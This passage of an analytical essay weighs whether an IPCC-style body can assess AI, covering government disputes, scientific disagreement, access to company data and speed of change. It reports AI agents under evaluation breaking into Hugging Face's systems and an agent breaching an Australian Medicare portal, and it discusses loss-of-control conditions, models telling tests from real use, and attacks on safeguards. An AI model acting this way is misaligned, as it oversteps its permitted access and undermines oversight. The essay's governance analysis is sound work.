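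The remaining governments have also disagreed with each other. By October 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of the next assessment. Many wanted all three in time for 2028, when countries will take stock of their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia argued most loudly for publishing some of them later, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an account of the March meeting in Bangkok, includes China in this group. They said developing countries needed more time to review the drafts. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October meeting in Addis Ababa also ended without a budget and that the chair suspended it.

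Governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget at an online session that ended on 4 December, but again put off talks on the timetable until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the outcome encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the official announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A UN report on AI that governments had to approve could be delayed in the same way. No government can hold up the International AI Safety Report like this, and the American refusal did not delay it.

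Climate science has also faced hostility from a leading state, but such hostility may do more damage in AI. The IPCC built up its methods and reputation over 37 years of American participation before losing it, whereas Bengio's report lost American backing after one full edition. The United States also matters more to AI than to climate science. Researchers can estimate most American carbon dioxide emissions from energy data even if the government stops reporting them, but American companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI models.

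China has been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Its declared purpose is cooperation on innovation, and it is not an assessment body like the IPCC. Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments. Several worried that it and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and minerals, would together deepen the division of AI governance into two blocs.

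During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi also agreed to meet again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) noted that the Washington visit had produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement on it gave little detail. None of this required the United States to endorse an international assessment, and the administration may well prefer to deal with China directly.

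The best evidence that shared assessments still have some effect is Tanner and colleagues' summary of a Forum for Cooperation on AI meeting on 23 July 2026. Participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Both reports cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and effects on personal autonomy, and find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The summary does not name the speakers, and people who attend such meetings are more likely than most to have read the reports. The two reports also share a chair, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

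According to the participants, the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. It has therefore had some influence on lawmaking in both rival countries. But the participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly published models.

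## Disputed science, company data and speed

Rivalry between governments affects who will support a shared assessment of AI. The other three objections to an "IPCC for AI" concern the assessment itself: scientists disagree about the risks, companies hold much of the evidence, and findings go out of date within months. The events of 2026 tested all three, and the objection about access to company data was the hardest to answer.

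### How far scientists disagree

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 states that its contributors disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Researchers also debated how likely AI was to disrupt the labour market on a large scale, enable biological attacks or escape society's control.

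By the second edition, Bengio and colleagues had robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Scientists disagree most about these risks, which include the most destructive possibilities.

AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues try to inform this choice by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are, but they offer no rule for making it.

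Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, gave a practical example at a session in Delhi on 20 February 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). She said governments might consider a universal basic income if AI is going to eliminate jobs, but retraining makes more sense if AI will mostly change them. According to the 2026 edition, economists disagree about which will happen.

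At the same session Bengio conceded that AI scientists, "maybe unlike in the case of climate", do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing research. But he replied that climate science has large uncertainties too. Nobody has enough past evidence to be sure that the climate will cross a particular tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Policymakers still have to pay attention, he said, because the damage could be catastrophic and scientists have some clues that it might happen.

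This is a good argument for taking an unproven risk seriously. Bengio asked for clues as well as severity, since otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would qualify. But the comparison does not show that the clues about AI are equally good. Climate scientists who study tipping points have well-tested physics and records of abrupt changes in the distant past. AI researchers have nothing comparable for what Bengio called "machines that are really smart and can change society". Climate science is also mostly settled, even though tipping points are uncertain, while the report is mainly about the uncertain part of AI science.

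The report deals with the future partly through scenarios, as the IPCC does. The 2026 edition has four from the OECD, which range from stagnation in AI capabilities by 2030 to faster progress than today's. The IPCC's scenarios are more informative because once climate scientists assume a level of emissions, they can calculate a range for the warming. There is no comparable theory for predicting how a given level of AI capability will affect society. Industry forecasts are not much help either. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in Delhi that he had used the company's AI assistant to grade the technology industry's past predictions, and that the average grade was 25 per cent.

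Some eminent researchers think the clues are very weak evidence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Hinton takes the threat seriously and is a senior adviser to the report. It would be hard to find climate scientists of similar standing who disagree so much about the basic danger.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether new evidence narrows such disagreements. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject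 of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: the system has a "misaligned" goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended; it is capable enough to pursue that goal; and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

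OpenAI stopped the agents, so the February statement was still defensible under the report's definition. The panel's definition sets a lower threshold, under which humans lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio chairs one of these bodies and co-chairs the other, but an official who reads both definitions could reach different conclusions about the same incident.

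In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object mainly to the panel's interpretation. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel presented a failure of security and corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also dislike its use of psychological terms such as "motivated reasoning" for model-generated text. They quote the admission in the brief that some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. In their view, governments can act without settling that question because corporate liability is already reason enough.

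Liability offers a partial way out of the evidence dilemma, because a court can hold a company responsible for a break-in whether or not anyone can estimate the chance of extinction. But the panel notes in the brief that causation is hard to establish, reasonable care is hard to define, and some losses would be too large for any one firm to cover. The charge that the panel lets companies off also seems too strong. The brief traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" of the incident.

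Salvaggio had made a broader version of the charge in July, against the panel's preliminary report. He compared official definitions of AI since 2019 and found that the OECD's definition that year still referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel's does not mention humans. He argued that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising for the industry. He considered the IPCC a better example because it plainly attributes global warming to human activity.

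Salvaggio was writing about the UN panel, and his criticism fits the International AI Safety Report less well. The report describes how developers build a model, stage by stage. Salvaggio supports his doubts about benchmarks (standardised tests of AI) by citing Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report's 2026 edition, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers. That edition uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test scores do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

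### What assessors can see inside a company

Researchers need a developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's cooperation. The report's writers can use only published sources, and the 2026 edition acknowledges that developers have incentives to withhold important information. OpenAI and Hugging Face were among its industry reviewers, but reviewers don't have to disclose embarrassing information.

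The second Key Update, a report on safeguards that the UK government published in November 2025, shows the effect. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each added protections to new models because their internal tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The update had to rely on the companies' accounts of the tests and the protections. Developers also supplied the success rates for one common kind of attack on safeguards, which worked about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. UNRIC's *AI explained*, in its summary of the UN panel's preliminary report, similarly reports that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

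A case in Australia shows how long a company can take to disclose a serious incident. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

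OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

That office heard about the breach three months after it happened, and OpenAI did not write to anyone in Australia for the first 83 days. Its security team knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days, and a legal duty to report quickly could have prevented that part of the delay. But for up to 54 days before then, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its agent had done, so in July even a report with full access to the company's findings could not have covered the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime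 minister, called the direct consequences minor. The case is still awkward for anyone who relies on published sources, since the fullest account became public only because a senator had asked for the documents.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a harder task with its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, because much of what it needed to know had happened inside OpenAI. The brief's web page lists as evidence disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It doesn't mention the panel having any access of its own. The brief's value as an independent assessment therefore depends heavily on what METR could see.

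*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an investigation carried out under tight limits. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million messages. They could not read everything, so they gave much of the work to one of OpenAI's models, which had been involved in the incident. OpenAI did not let them use the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents. It gave them a much more complete set of data only towards the end, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of events then "shifted greatly".

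OpenAI also decided which dates they could examine. Jackson and Ford give the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when the activity began according to the UN panel. The panel had to rely largely on OpenAI's account for the earlier weeks.

Hugging Face could check part of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the company had carried out its own forensic analysis and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Services Australia, by contrast, learned about the breach of its portal from OpenAI, so assessors cannot count on every victim to have noticed a breach.

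These gaps do little to weaken the panel's main conclusions. It found that stopping one incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents, and it declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Neither point depends on the missing weeks. The panel also explained how training can produce misaligned goals, but that explanation is harder to confirm in this case because no outside investigator had access to the main model.

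Several proposals aim to improve access to company data. Suleyman and his co-authors hoped in 2023 that companies would share data voluntarily with a panel they trusted. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators, wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies choosing to bring in outsiders or share data. The UN panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems. It noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

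Australia's plan is the most concrete. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government announced the regulator on 10 November in response to the Medicare breach. According to Information Age, the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

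Such a law would help the International AI Safety Report only indirectly. A national regulator collects evidence for its own government, which may not want to publish it. Australia has so far withheld the full text of its review of the breach, and Albanese suggested that the reason was national security. An international assessment would benefit if governments agreed to share what they learned. The United States would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there, but it no longer backs the report.

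### Keeping up with the technology

The International AI Safety Report comes out far more often than an IPCC assessment, but Bengio soon decided that a yearly edition was too slow. In the foreword to the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, he wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. The second Key Update followed in November.

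The January 2025 edition was certainly dated by then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions, models released in early 2024 had answered less than 5 per cent correctly, and by August 2025 the best models managed about 26 per cent. Researchers also measure AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a system can complete in half its attempts, counted in the time a person would need. That length had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had also more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12.

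Such figures are easy to misread. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. This does not contradict the Key Update's figure of two hours, which requires success only half the time, but a minister could easily remember either number as the length of task that AI can complete.

The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of what a yearly report can miss. This test, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, 13 months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for the company's new model, more than sixteen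 times as high.

The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, so it could have included the first figure but not the second. The October update had described success rates on realistic workplace tasks as low, which was correct at the time. An employment minister who still relied on that description in November 2026 would have been badly out of date. The 2026 edition was about two months behind the research when it appeared. If the next edition comes out a year later, some readers will by then be using evidence that is 14 months old. On the IPCC's timetable of at least five years, an assessment begun in October 2025 would be complete in late 2030 at the earliest.

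General warnings stay relevant longer than scores do. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told another session in Delhi that autonomous agents were a key emerging risk, meaning agents that run for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with each other. He said this four months before the Medicare breach and five months before the one at Hugging Face. The finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss, should also outlast any particular score. Bengio recommended that policymakers likewise agree on high-level principles, because "the details are going to change".

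Shorter publications can fill some of the gap between editions, and Bengio promised in Delhi to keep supporting this kind of reporting. The UN panel likewise combines annual reports with thematic briefs on emerging issues. Its September brief came out ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and less than four weeks after METR's findings. To publish that fast, the panel released an "advance unedited version" and relied on an investigation that had lasted six days. A Key Update on the same subject would have required the same choice between waiting for better evidence and publishing while governments were still paying attention.

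Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, told the first Delhi session that her team had reviewed a couple of hundred publications a day during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI assessment could in principle review research that quickly, but only once the research exists. Bengio pointed out that scientific papers lag behind the technology because studies involving people take months. A developer may replace a model before researchers have measured how it affects its users or their jobs.
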